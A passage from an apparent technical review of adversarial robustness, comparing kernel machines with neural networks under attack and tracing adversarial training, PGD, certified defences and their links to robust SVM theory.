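| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |

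The kernel machines do much better than the networks on clothing images. At 8/255 the Laplacian SVM still classifies 69 percent of the images correctly, compared with 27 percent for LeNet and almost none for WideResNet. On KMNIST, both networks do better than the kernel machines at 8/255, but the Laplacian models are slightly ahead of LeNet at 20/255. The Gaussian SVM is no better than LeNet on KMNIST at any of these budgets.

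Gaussian logistic regression gave the most striking result, keeping 73.4 percent accuracy on KMNIST at an attack budget of 40/255 without any adversarial training. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0 percent, an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1 percent, and a Gaussian SVM 16.2 percent. The study's SVM results are inconsistent, as a separate table in its appendix gives 3.9 percent at the same budget.

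### Weighing the KMNIST result

The comparison with adversarially trained networks is less favourable to kernels than it looks. The researchers trained the KMNIST networks on perturbations of up to 16/255, so a test at 40/255 uses perturbations two and a half times as large as any in training. Networks trained at 40/255 might have done much better, but the study did not include any.

The result is also unusual among kernel machines. Gaussian ridge regression kept 12.5 percent, about the same as the Laplacian models in the table. All of these are below the adversarially trained LeNet. Neither the Gaussian kernel nor the logistic loss gives such robustness alone, and it is unclear why the combination does.

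Gaussian logistic regression gains robustness but loses some accuracy on clean images. It classifies 87.0 percent of clean Fashion images correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for LeNet. On the digits, it scores 97.5 percent and LeNet scores 98.9 percent. It is also less accurate than almost all the other models on clean KMNIST images.

The advantage of kernels is also less consistent outside small grey images. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, kernel machines beat the fully connected networks on four of the five pairs of classes tested, by up to 4 percentage points, but LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines under l-infinity attacks. On tabular data, the fully connected network was clearly more robust for census records, and it beat plain kernel ridge regression for phishing websites at two of the three attack budgets. The best kernel method on the phishing data was the recursive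 feature machine, which learns how much weight to give each input coordinate and combination of coordinates.

A more serious concern is that the attacks may not have found the worst changes. Researchers developed both attacks for neural networks, and both follow the slope of the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on differences between class scores. Han and Rubinstein had warned that score differences can mislead an attack on a narrow Gaussian kernel, and the study did not try their ratio method. Their attack's average change of 18 would fit within a 40/255 budget if it were spread evenly over at least 115 pixels. They attacked SVMs on a different set of images, so this does not show that the 73.4 percent is wrong, but it suggests that the ratio method is worth trying.

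The researchers checked for misleading gradients with a third attack, SPSA, which does not use the model's computed gradient. It shifts all the pixels slightly in random directions and estimates the gradient from how the loss changes. If SPSA causes more errors than projected gradient descent, the computed gradients must be unreliable.

Gradient attacks overstated the robustness of classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with a large number of random wave-like functions. On KMNIST at 40/255, one such model kept 71.2 percent accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 8.1 percent under SPSA. The researchers attribute this to very high frequencies among the random functions, which make the score ripple so that its slope at a single point is a poor guide for an attack. If tested only with gradient attacks, this weak model would have shown almost the same robust accuracy as Gaussian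 logistic regression.

For Gaussian logistic regression, SPSA did less damage than projected gradient descent on clothing and digits. The researchers do not report this check on KMNIST, the source of the 73.4 percent figure, although an adversarially trained version of the same model passed it there. The check is also quite weak. Against the Laplacian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, SPSA left 69 percent accuracy, while projected gradient descent left 11 percent. SPSA also estimates the slope from tiny changes, so it can get stuck in the same places as a gradient attack.

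To avoid choosing a single budget, the researchers also searched for the smallest change that flipped the label of each of 423 KMNIST images. The median change was nearly twice as large for Gaussian logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks. However, the search used the same kind of gradient attack, so it could overestimate the distance to the boundary but not underestimate it.

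The evidence indicates that some kernel machines are more robust to attack than ordinary neural networks on small greyscale images, especially images of clothing. It does not establish that they match networks trained against attacks as strong as those used in testing.

### The role of width and smoothness

T. T. Wang's 2021 MIT thesis, *Adversarial examples in simpler settings*, found that linear and Gaussian SVMs are not robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* finds that Gaussian machines can be robust if properly tuned. The findings differ partly because the two studies use different standards of robustness. On clothing images with a perturbation of 20/255, the second study's Gaussian SVM falls from 89.6 to 8.3 percent accuracy, which is fragile by any practical standard but better than the 0.2 percent of an undefended LeNet.

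In the study's tests of kernel ridge regression, narrower Laplacian kernels generally had higher robust accuracy under strong attacks, but often had lower clean accuracy. The pattern for Gaussian kernels was less regular and varied between datasets. The researchers also compared kernels ranging in smoothness from the sharply peaked Laplacian to the very smooth Gaussian. Less smooth kernels were more robust on the KMNIST, digit and house-number datasets, but there was no clear pattern on the clothing dataset.

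These findings can be consistent with the feature-space formula, in which a narrow kernel magnifies a change to the input, because the formula gives only an upper limit on how much the score can fall. The actual fall also depends on w and on the direction of the change. A narrow kernel may improve robustness, for example by enclosing a class more tightly, or it may only cause the attack to get stuck, as it did for Han and Rubinstein. We can't distinguish these effects from the width and smoothness tests, which used only projected gradient descent.

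### Training a kernel machine against input changes

The study also includes a method for training kernel classifiers against changes to the inputs themselves. Let f(x) be the score and ∇f(x) its gradient, the list of its slopes in each input coordinate. A small change δ alters the score by about ∇f(x)·δ. With an l-infinity budget of ε, this is at most ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, by the same dual-norm argument as for a linear score. The logistic loss never rises faster than the score margin falls, so for two classes the method solves

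minimise Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + ½λ‖f‖_H²,

where ‖f‖_H is the length of w in the feature space. The problem is convex. A closer approximation would multiply each gradient term by the slope of the loss at that example, so that confidently classified examples cost little, but this would make the problem non-convex.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is w at every point, and the middle term becomes mε‖w‖₁ for m examples. The method then reduces to the safe but inefficient norm penalty that covers a budget of ε for every example. When the score is nonlinear, the objective bounds only a linear approximation to the worst loss. The score can fall further than this approximation does, so a low objective value does not guarantee robustness at large budgets.

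An ordinary two-class kernel machine stores one coefficient for each training example. This one also stores a coefficient for every input coordinate of every example, so each 784-pixel image has 785 coefficients. The algorithm keeps a perturbation δᵢ for each example. It alternates between adjusting the coefficients to lower the loss with the perturbations held fixed, and moving each δᵢ along the current gradient of the score, cutting any coordinate larger than ε back to ε. This resembles adversarial training, except that the algorithm estimates the perturbation's effect from the gradient at the clean input instead of evaluating the score at the perturbed input.

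The method requires a smooth kernel, so it works with the Gaussian but not the Laplacian. For ten classes, the researchers restrict the form of the coefficients to keep their number manageable, and the problem is no longer convex.

Gaussian logistic regression trained to resist attacks held up better under attack than the ordinary version. On clothing, KMNIST and digits, it was also harder to fool on the median image than every other model compared. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 88.4 percent on KMNIST and the lowest of all the models on clothing. Training it on ten classes took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary version and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

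## How does adversarial training extend the robust SVM?

Adversarial training of a neural network, like the first robust SVMs, gives each training example its own perturbation budget and minimises the sum of the examples' worst-case losses. The dual norm gives the worst-case loss exactly for a linear classifier, but a network has no such formula, so training relies either on an attack that may miss the worst perturbation or on a bound that may overstate the loss.

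Interest in the problem grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes to an image could make an accurate network mislabel it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. They also measured how a squared-norm penalty affects linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.0001 to 1 increased the average change needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The penalty thus protected against perturbed inputs, as the SVM theory predicts, but it also raised the test error from 7.4 to 20 percent. Two small networks misclassified only about 1.6 percent of test images, yet changes of about 0.06 per pixel were enough to fool them.

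### A penalty inside the loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial training cheap enough to use routinely. They began with logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss is log(1 + exp(−score margin)). An attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can lower every score margin by ε‖w‖₁. The loss only rises as the score margin falls, so training against the worst case means solving

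minimise the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The paper's formula multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label as well. This is correct for positive examples, but for negative examples it would make the attack reduce the loss.

Ordinary l1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss after the logarithm is taken, whereas adversarial training puts the norm inside the logarithm. The table shows the difference for the score margins used earlier, with ε‖w‖₁ = 0.6.

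| Score margin | Ordinary loss | Worst loss | Increase under attack | Increase from an l1 penalty of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 0.6 |

The attack adds almost nothing to the loss on an example that the model classifies confidently. The hinge loss behaves similarly but cuts off sharply. Weight decay applies its full penalty however confidently the model classifies the examples, so Goodfellow and colleagues regard it as more pessimistic than adversarial training. They also warn that the loss added by the attack does not always fade. If the model cannot fit the data well, its score margins stay small and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

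In an appendix, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, extended the analysis to any norm. They proved that the worst-case logistic loss is still convex in w, although the increase caused by the attack is not. Take a single positive example at x = 1, a budget of 0.5, no offset and a positive weight w. The increase is

log(1 + exp(−w/2)) − log(1 + exp(−w)).

The loss added by the adversary is zero at w = 0, peaks at about 0.19 near w = 1.8 and falls below 0.01 by w = 10, whereas a norm penalty would keep growing. If some boundary separates the classes and lies farther from every training point than the budget, lengthening w drives the worst-case loss towards zero but never to it, so no finite w is best. Huang and colleagues showed that the solution stays finite when the gap between the classes is less than twice the budget. They conclude that training against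 an adversary is a weaker form of regularisation than a penalty.

### The comparison with weight decay

On MNIST 3s and 7s, a change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error of an ordinary logistic regression from 1.6 to 99 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with weight decay on a different model, the maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. An l1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, kept training error above 5 percent. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

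Their explanation is that weight decay overestimates the attacker. With ten classes, the penalty treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, although one perturbation usually cannot line up with all ten weight vectors. Hidden layers make the overestimate worse. The result fits the derivation but is a weak test of it. The penalty covered only one layer, and they were looking for lower error on clean digits, so the comparison does not show which network would better resist an attack.

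"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attacks a network by treating its loss as linear near the input. The most damaging l-infinity change is then ε times the sign of the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. This fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression and approximate for other models. The paper trains networks on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss at the attacked input, recomputing the attack as the weights change. This reduced a large maxout network's clean error from 1.14 to 0.78 percent. Under attack, a network of this kind had an error of 89.4 percent without adversarial training and 17.9 percent with it. Training with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel instead gave an error of 86.2 percent under attack.

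A linear classifier's score has the same slope everywhere, but a network's score can be nearly flat around the training examples and steep between them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial training is clearly useful only for models with at least one hidden layer, since only these can represent a function with this shape.

### The same problem with a network inside

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Here it is below the per-point robust SVM:

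SVM: min over (w, b) of { r(w, b) + Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) }

Network: min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

In the second line, θ stands for the network's weights, L is usually the cross-entropy loss, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, here an l-infinity ball. In both problems the learner moves first and the adversary then perturbs each example separately. The network version has no explicit penalty r, and its average is over the whole data distribution, which training approximates with a sample.

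Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the inner maximum as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image at every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the edge of its range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights using the loss at the final point.

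This search finds the exact answer when the score is linear. For the earlier classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the search starts at the clean point (3, 1), which has label +1, and uses a budget of 1 and steps of 0.5. With the logistic loss, two steps lead to (2, 0), where the score margin is 1, the same value as the closed form gives (8 − 7). A third step would overshoot to (1.5, −0.5), and step 4 of the procedure would bring the point back to (2, 0). With the hinge loss, the point would never move, because that loss is flat at a score margin of 8.

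For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8/255 and 7 steps of size 2/255, so each weight update needed seven extra gradient computations.

### What the search cannot guarantee

PGD returns an allowed perturbation, so the loss it finds is at most the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the robust SVM minimises the worst-case loss itself. A network's loss is also non-convex in its weights, with or without an adversary, so training may stop at a poor solution. A failed attack on a trained network does not prove that the network is robust, since a better search might succeed.

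The weight update in step 5 needs a justification too, because the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient taken at the exact worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Huang and colleagues had proved a similar result for losses that are differentiable almost everywhere. But ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the adversarial training loss drops steadily in practice.

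Their main evidence that the search is good enough is that repeated runs reach similar losses. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had tightly clustered losses, with no outliers. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will find much worse perturbations, though they concede that isolated ones may exist. The conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack.

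The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks in percent.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| One gradient-sign step | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Longest PGD run | 89.3 | 45.8 |

The longest attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell with each increase in attack effort, so even the bottom row is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The same kind of CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2 percent on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points.

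Robust accuracy has risen a lot since then. The best network in Bai and colleagues' 2025 comparison reached about 71 percent on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with the same budget, but this was still more than 20 points below its clean accuracy.

After PGD training, small networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. One of Zhou and colleagues' adversarial SVMs had failed in the same way on spam web pages when its assumed attacker was too strong. A larger network can avoid this failure by learning a more complicated boundary, which a linear SVM cannot do. Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case training loss fell as they increased the network's capacity.

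### From a worst case to a gradient penalty

A cheaper approach replaces the search with a first-order expansion. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, approximate the loss at x + δ by L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ, where ∇L(x) is the gradient with respect to the input. The last term is linear in δ, so the dual norm applies again:

worst loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖∗.

Adversarial training with a small budget thus acts like a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The δ that most increases the loss follows the same rules as for a linear SVM, with the gradient in place of w, so an l-infinity budget gives the fast gradient sign method. For an l1 budget, Shaham and colleagues show digits that a network misclassified after a change to a single pixel.

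For logistic regression, the size of the gradient is ‖w‖∗ times the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, so the protective term shrinks for confident predictions. The convex training method in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* loses this property.

The approximation is accurate only when the loss is nearly linear over the whole budget. For the three examples in the table above, it predicts increases of 0.03, 0.23 and 0.44, close to the true 0.04, 0.27 and 0.47. With a budget ten times as large, so that ε‖w‖₁ = 6, the loss on the example with a score margin of 3 increases by 3.0, but the approximation predicts 0.28. The approximation can be even less accurate for a network, because the score is also nonlinear in the input. Training can then make the penalty small by flattening the loss at the training examples while leaving it steep a short distance away.

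Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large perturbation budget learned to handle only those perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. With smaller budgets, a one-step attack often came close to what PGD found, so training on it was reasonable.

Early results from one-step training overstated how robust the networks were. Shaham and colleagues made 1,203 adversarial digits, and an ordinary network misclassified all of them. After retraining with l-infinity perturbations, the network classified 80 percent of them correctly, and its accuracy on clean digits rose from 99.09 to 99.33 percent. But those images were made to fool the old weights, and the new attacks on the retrained network used only a single step. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham's paper reports 70 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.7 per pixel. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker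 can turn every image a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly, so the one-step attack must have missed many perturbations that would have fooled the network.

Huang and colleagues used the same expansion to estimate the distance to the boundary. For each wrong class, they divide the gap between the two class probabilities by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients, and keep the smallest result. This applies the linear formula, score over ‖w‖∗, to the network's linear approximation. Moving an input in the resulting direction was a slightly more effective attack than following the gradient of the loss. Both attacks take only one step, but the first requires one gradient per class, so they did not train with it. Under that attack, with an l2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST, a small convolutional network with ordinary training was 50 percent accurate. Training on the mixed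 loss of Goodfellow and colleagues raised accuracy to 90 percent, and training only on perturbed inputs raised it to 96 percent.

### Recovering a bound through duality

A certificate requires an upper bound on the damage. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested one based on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. The bounds they list for eight layers of a well-known image classifier multiply to about 790,000, which would allow an image change of length 0.001 to shift the final scores by up to 790. This bound is valid but far too loose to certify anything.

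Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, obtained a much tighter bound. For each wrong class, they look for the smallest value, over all allowed perturbations, of the true class's score minus that class's score. If all these values are positive, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label.

The obstacle is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the perturbations can bring a unit's input anywhere between −1 and 3. The possible pairs of input and output form a bent line, which is not a convex set. Wong and Kolter replace it with the triangle that has this line as two of its sides. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation. With every other unit relaxed in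 this way, finding the smallest gap becomes a linear programme. The relaxed network can produce every output the real one can, as well as others, so the programme's answer is never larger than the true smallest gap.

Solving this programme for every example and every class would be too slow. But every feasible solution of the dual programme gives a valid lower bound on the gap, so there is no need to find the best one. Wong and Kolter pick a good one by a fixed rule. Computing it takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, which ends in a vector ν with one entry per input coordinate. The bound has the form

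gap ≥ (a linear term in x) − ε‖ν‖₁ − (a correction for the relaxed units).

With no hidden layers, ν is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors up to sign, the correction is zero, and the bound equals the exact worst-case score margin of a linear classifier. For a budget measured in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces the l1 norm. The same mathematics gives the range of each unit's input. In the first layer, this range is exactly w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁, where w and b are the unit's weights and offset. The method then computes the ranges for deeper layers one layer at a time.

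Globerson and Roweis had used duality for the same purpose in 2006. Their adversary's problem was already linear, so taking the dual was exact, whereas for a network it is exact only for the relaxed problem. Wong and Kolter train the network to minimise a loss computed from the bound, and this loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| | Per-point robust SVM | PGD training | Certified training |
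|---|---|---|---|
| What training minimises | The exact worst loss | A lower bound on it | An upper bound on it |
| Convex in the weights | Yes, with a convex penalty | No | No |
| Certificate for an input | Yes, exact | No | Yes, but it may reject safe inputs |

The next table gives their error rates in percent for l-infinity budgets. The last column is the clean error of an ordinarily trained network.

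| Data and budget | Clean | Under PGD | Certified bound | Ordinary training, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 | 1.07 |
| Clothing images, 0.1 | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 | 9.36 |
| Human activity recognition, 0.05 | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 | 4.95 |
| House numbers, 0.01 | 20.38 | 33.74 | 40.67 | 16.01 |

The attack gives a lower limit of 4.11 percent on the MNIST network's worst-case error on these test images, and the bound gives an upper limit of 5.82 percent, which holds for any future attack. For the ordinary MNIST network, the limits are 81.68 and 100 percent, so the bound is informative only for networks trained to make it so. On clothing images, training for the guarantee more than doubles the clean error. The MNIST budget is also only a third of the one Mądry and colleagues used.

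The certificate also applies to new inputs with unknown labels. If the bound shows that no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class, then no attack within that budget can have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. A system that flags every input without this guarantee will catch all such attacks, but it will also flag some harmless inputs.

Scale was the main limitation. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, with 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. The method in effect sends one extra example through the network for every input coordinate, and more for every relaxed unit, which Wong and Kolter call completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images. A rival method from the same period, by Raghunathan and colleagues, used semidefinite programming and applied only to two-layer networks. By Wong and Kolter's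 account, it guaranteed an error of at most 35 percent on MNIST.

### Did the SVM work influence adversarial training?

The papers' reference lists are better evidence of whether adversarial training drew on the robust SVM than the similarity of the formulas is, because two groups can arrive at the same min-max problem separately.

| Work | Robust SVM work cited | Robust optimisation cited |
|---|---|---|
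| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | None | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | None | None |
| Huang and colleagues, 2015 | None | None |
| Shaham and colleagues, 2015 | Xu and colleagues | Textbook, survey and *Robust Regression and Lasso* |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Torkamani's 2016 thesis on robust large-margin methods | Textbook and Abraham Wald's papers from 1939 onwards |
| Wong and Kolter, 2017 | Xu and colleagues | Textbook |

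Training on adversarial examples seems to have been invented independently. Szegedy and colleagues compared it to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of retraining a model on the examples it gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues reached the dual norm by working out the algebra for logistic regression and comparing the result with weight decay. Huang and colleagues posted the general min-max problem in November 2015 without citing any work on robust optimisation.

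In the same month, Shaham and colleagues arrived at the same min-max problem with a method they present as inspired by robust optimisation. They describe the SVM and Lasso theorems as examples of the link between robustness and regularisation. This is the clearest case of adversarial training drawing on the SVM work. Mądry and colleagues cite both papers from that month for earlier versions of the min-max problem, so a line of citations runs from the 2009 SVM theorem to the standard form of adversarial training. But that line passes through a paper that reinterpreted an existing method, so the SVM work supplied an explanation and a vocabulary for the method rather than the method itself.

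Wong and Kolter cite Xu and colleagues as an example of robust optimisation applied to linear models, and describe their own work as the next step in that connection. Their technique comes from convex relaxation and linear programming duality, and does not draw on the theorem about total budgets. All six papers perturb each example separately, the approach that Xu and colleagues set out to replace.

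None of the six papers cites Globerson and Roweis, or Dekel and Shamir, whose 2008 algorithm attacked the current classifier on each example before updating it. That algorithm is the closest SVM counterpart of today's adversarial training loop, but it seems to have had no influence on the loop's development, although uncited influence remains possible. By 2009, Xu and colleagues had already described the adversarial application in print, giving spammers who alter their messages as one reason for a min-max formulation.

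### Budgets in the hidden layers

A network's hidden layers turn the input into a list of features, so one can also perturb those features, as some robust kernel methods do. Szegedy and colleagues did this from the start, keeping a pool of adversarial examples for each layer of a small network and training the layers above on them. Test error on MNIST fell below 1.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for weight decay alone. Adversarial examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input.

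Later experiments gave a different result for training with perturbed hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when hidden units have no upper limit, the network learns to make their outputs very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters. If a ReLU layer's outputs double and the next layer's weights halve, the network computes the same function, but a perturbation of the same size in that layer has half the effect. The score margin of an SVM depends on scale in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the earlier success came from a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. Kernel methods avoid the problem because the kernel fixes the feature space in advance, which lets Ribeiro and colleagues turn a limit on feature-space perturbations into a guarantee about inputs.

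Huang and colleagues compared training on perturbed inputs with training on perturbed hidden features on CIFAR-10, attacking the inputs of the trained networks with an l2 budget of 0.5. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 73.8 percent with ordinary training, 75.9 percent with perturbed inputs, and 57.4 percent with perturbed hidden features. They attribute the low accuracy of the last method to the lower layers of the learned networks, which turned a small change in the image into a change in the features far larger than the training budget allowed.

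The same issue is sharper for language models because their inputs are discrete. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. An attacker who edits text can only swap, add or delete tokens, and so can't take a gradient step in the text itself. PGD can perturb the embeddings instead, but the budget then describes a set of vectors rather than a set of texts. If the nearest embedding to a token's own is at distance 1, an l2 budget of 0.5 for that token allows no substitutions. A budget of 2 allows at least one, but it also includes a continuum of vectors that no text can produce.

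## Which classifier does adversarial training of a linear model find?

On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the SVM's boundary, even without a penalty on w. If the training examples are adversarially perturbed, gradient descent converges to a robust SVM's boundary, provided the perturbations are small enough that some linear boundary still classifies every perturbed example correctly.

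### The SVM without a penalty

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent on separable data keeps lengthening w forever. The boundary depends only on the direction of w, and Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this direction converges to that of the separable SVM. This preference for one separating boundary over the others is called implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss.

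This happens because each example's influence on w is about exp(−score margin) once the margins are large. Suppose w has length 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary. Their score margins are 10 and 15, so the nearer one has e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much influence. When w has length 20, the ratio is about 22,000. As w grows, only the nearest points, which are the support vectors, continue to have a meaningful influence.

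The classifiers in this section have no offset b, so their boundaries pass through the origin.

### Training under attack

Now suppose that gradient descent minimises the worst-case loss, with a budget of ε for each example. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent then converges in direction to the solution of

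minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is the separable SVM with each score margin replaced by its worst-case value. It surrounds every training point with a ball of allowed perturbations and finds the separating boundary whose Euclidean distance to the nearest ball is largest. Gradient descent gives rise to the l2 norm in the objective, and the attacker's norm determines the dual norm in the constraint. As ε approaches the largest budget that any boundary can withstand, the solution approaches the boundary with the largest margin in the attacker's norm. Huan Xu, the first author of the 2009 SVM theorem, is also an author of this paper.

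*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both have label +1. The ordinary SVM is w = (1.6, 0.8), which gives them score margins of 1 and 1.2.

Now let an l-infinity attacker change each coordinate by up to 1/4. If both weights are positive, the worst score margin of the first point is

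w₁/2 + w₂/4 − (w₁ + w₂)/4 = w₁/4.

The second weight drops out of the constraint because the attacker can erase the point's second coordinate. The constraint then requires w₁ to be at least 4. The shortest such w is (4, 0), which also gives the second point a worst score margin of 1. The ordinary SVM also classifies both points correctly under this attack, with worst score margins of 0.4 and 0.6. But raising the lower margin to 1 would require scaling its weights up to (4, 2), which is longer than (4, 0).

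The table gives the robust SVM for several budgets.

| Budget | Robust SVM | Angle from the first axis | Smallest l-infinity distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8) | 26.6° | 0.417 |
| l2, 0.25 | (2.89, 1.45) | 26.6° | 0.417 |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | (2.19, 0.82) | 20.6° | 0.432 |
| l-infinity, 0.25 | (4, 0) | 0° | 0.5 |

An l2 budget changes the length of w but not its direction. Suppose the boundary for some direction has all the points on the correct side, the nearest at Euclidean distance γ. A w of length s in that direction has a smallest worst-case score margin of s(γ − ε), so s must be at least 1/(γ − ε) to satisfy the constraints. This minimum length is smallest for the direction with the largest γ, for every ε below that γ. So l2 adversarial training of a linear model on such data reaches the same boundary as ordinary training.

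### When no boundary withstands the attack

All of this assumes that the data stay separable under attack. With a larger budget the solution is finite, as Huang and colleagues showed for the logistic loss. Li and colleagues later proved that for the exponential loss, exp(−score margin), the solution is the same as that of ordinary training with a norm penalty. The exponential loss is close to the logistic loss when margins are large.

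The derivation is short. Under attack, each example's loss is exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) multiplied by exp(ε‖w‖∗), and this factor is the same for every example. Taking the logarithm of the average loss gives

log(average ordinary loss) + ε‖w‖∗.

Minimising this is equivalent to minimising the average ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖∗, where λ is ε times the ordinary loss of the final classifier. So with the exponential loss, even a per-point budget amounts to a norm penalty, while the exact equality for the hinge loss required a total budget and non-separable data.

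The resulting classifier may be useless. In the two-point example, no boundary keeps both points correctly classified when the l-infinity budget exceeds 0.5, and with a budget of 0.6 the best w is zero.

### How long it takes

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied l2 attacks on logistic regression in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, published a month before Li and colleagues' paper. They proved that adversarial training moves the boundary at least ε away from every training point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as ε approaches the SVM's distance γ. They did not identify the limiting direction.

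Their argument is easiest to follow for the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that adds yx to w whenever it gets an example wrong. The adversarial version attacks the current example first, and adds the attacked example if the attack succeeds. This is close to the algorithm that Dekel and Shamir used against deleted features in 2008. Suppose every example has length at most 1, and let u be the SVM's direction, with length 1. Each update increases w·u by at least γ − ε. It increases ‖w‖₂² by at most (1 + ε)², because the attacked example is on the wrong side of the current boundary. After T updates from zero,

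T(γ − ε) ≤ w·u ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ √T(1 + ε),

so T is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))². With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the algorithm makes at most 196 updates, and every training point then lies at least 0.4 from the boundary.

Ordinary gradient descent can take far longer from a bad start. Charles and colleagues consider a single positive example at (1, 0) and an initial w that points along the other axis. Starting from (0, 5) with steps of size 1, ordinary logistic regression needs about 30,000 steps before the example lies 0.9 from the boundary. With attacks of size 0.9, it needs seven. Ordinary training never changes the second weight, so the first has to outgrow it at a logarithmic pace, whereas the attack shrinks the second weight directly. (The paper's formula for this example gives more than e⁵⁰ steps for ordinary training, which is far too many, but the slowdown is real.)

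The speed depends on combining attacks with gradient steps. Charles and colleagues proved that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features if each round of training instead returns an arbitrary classifier that separates the original examples and all the attacked ones so far.

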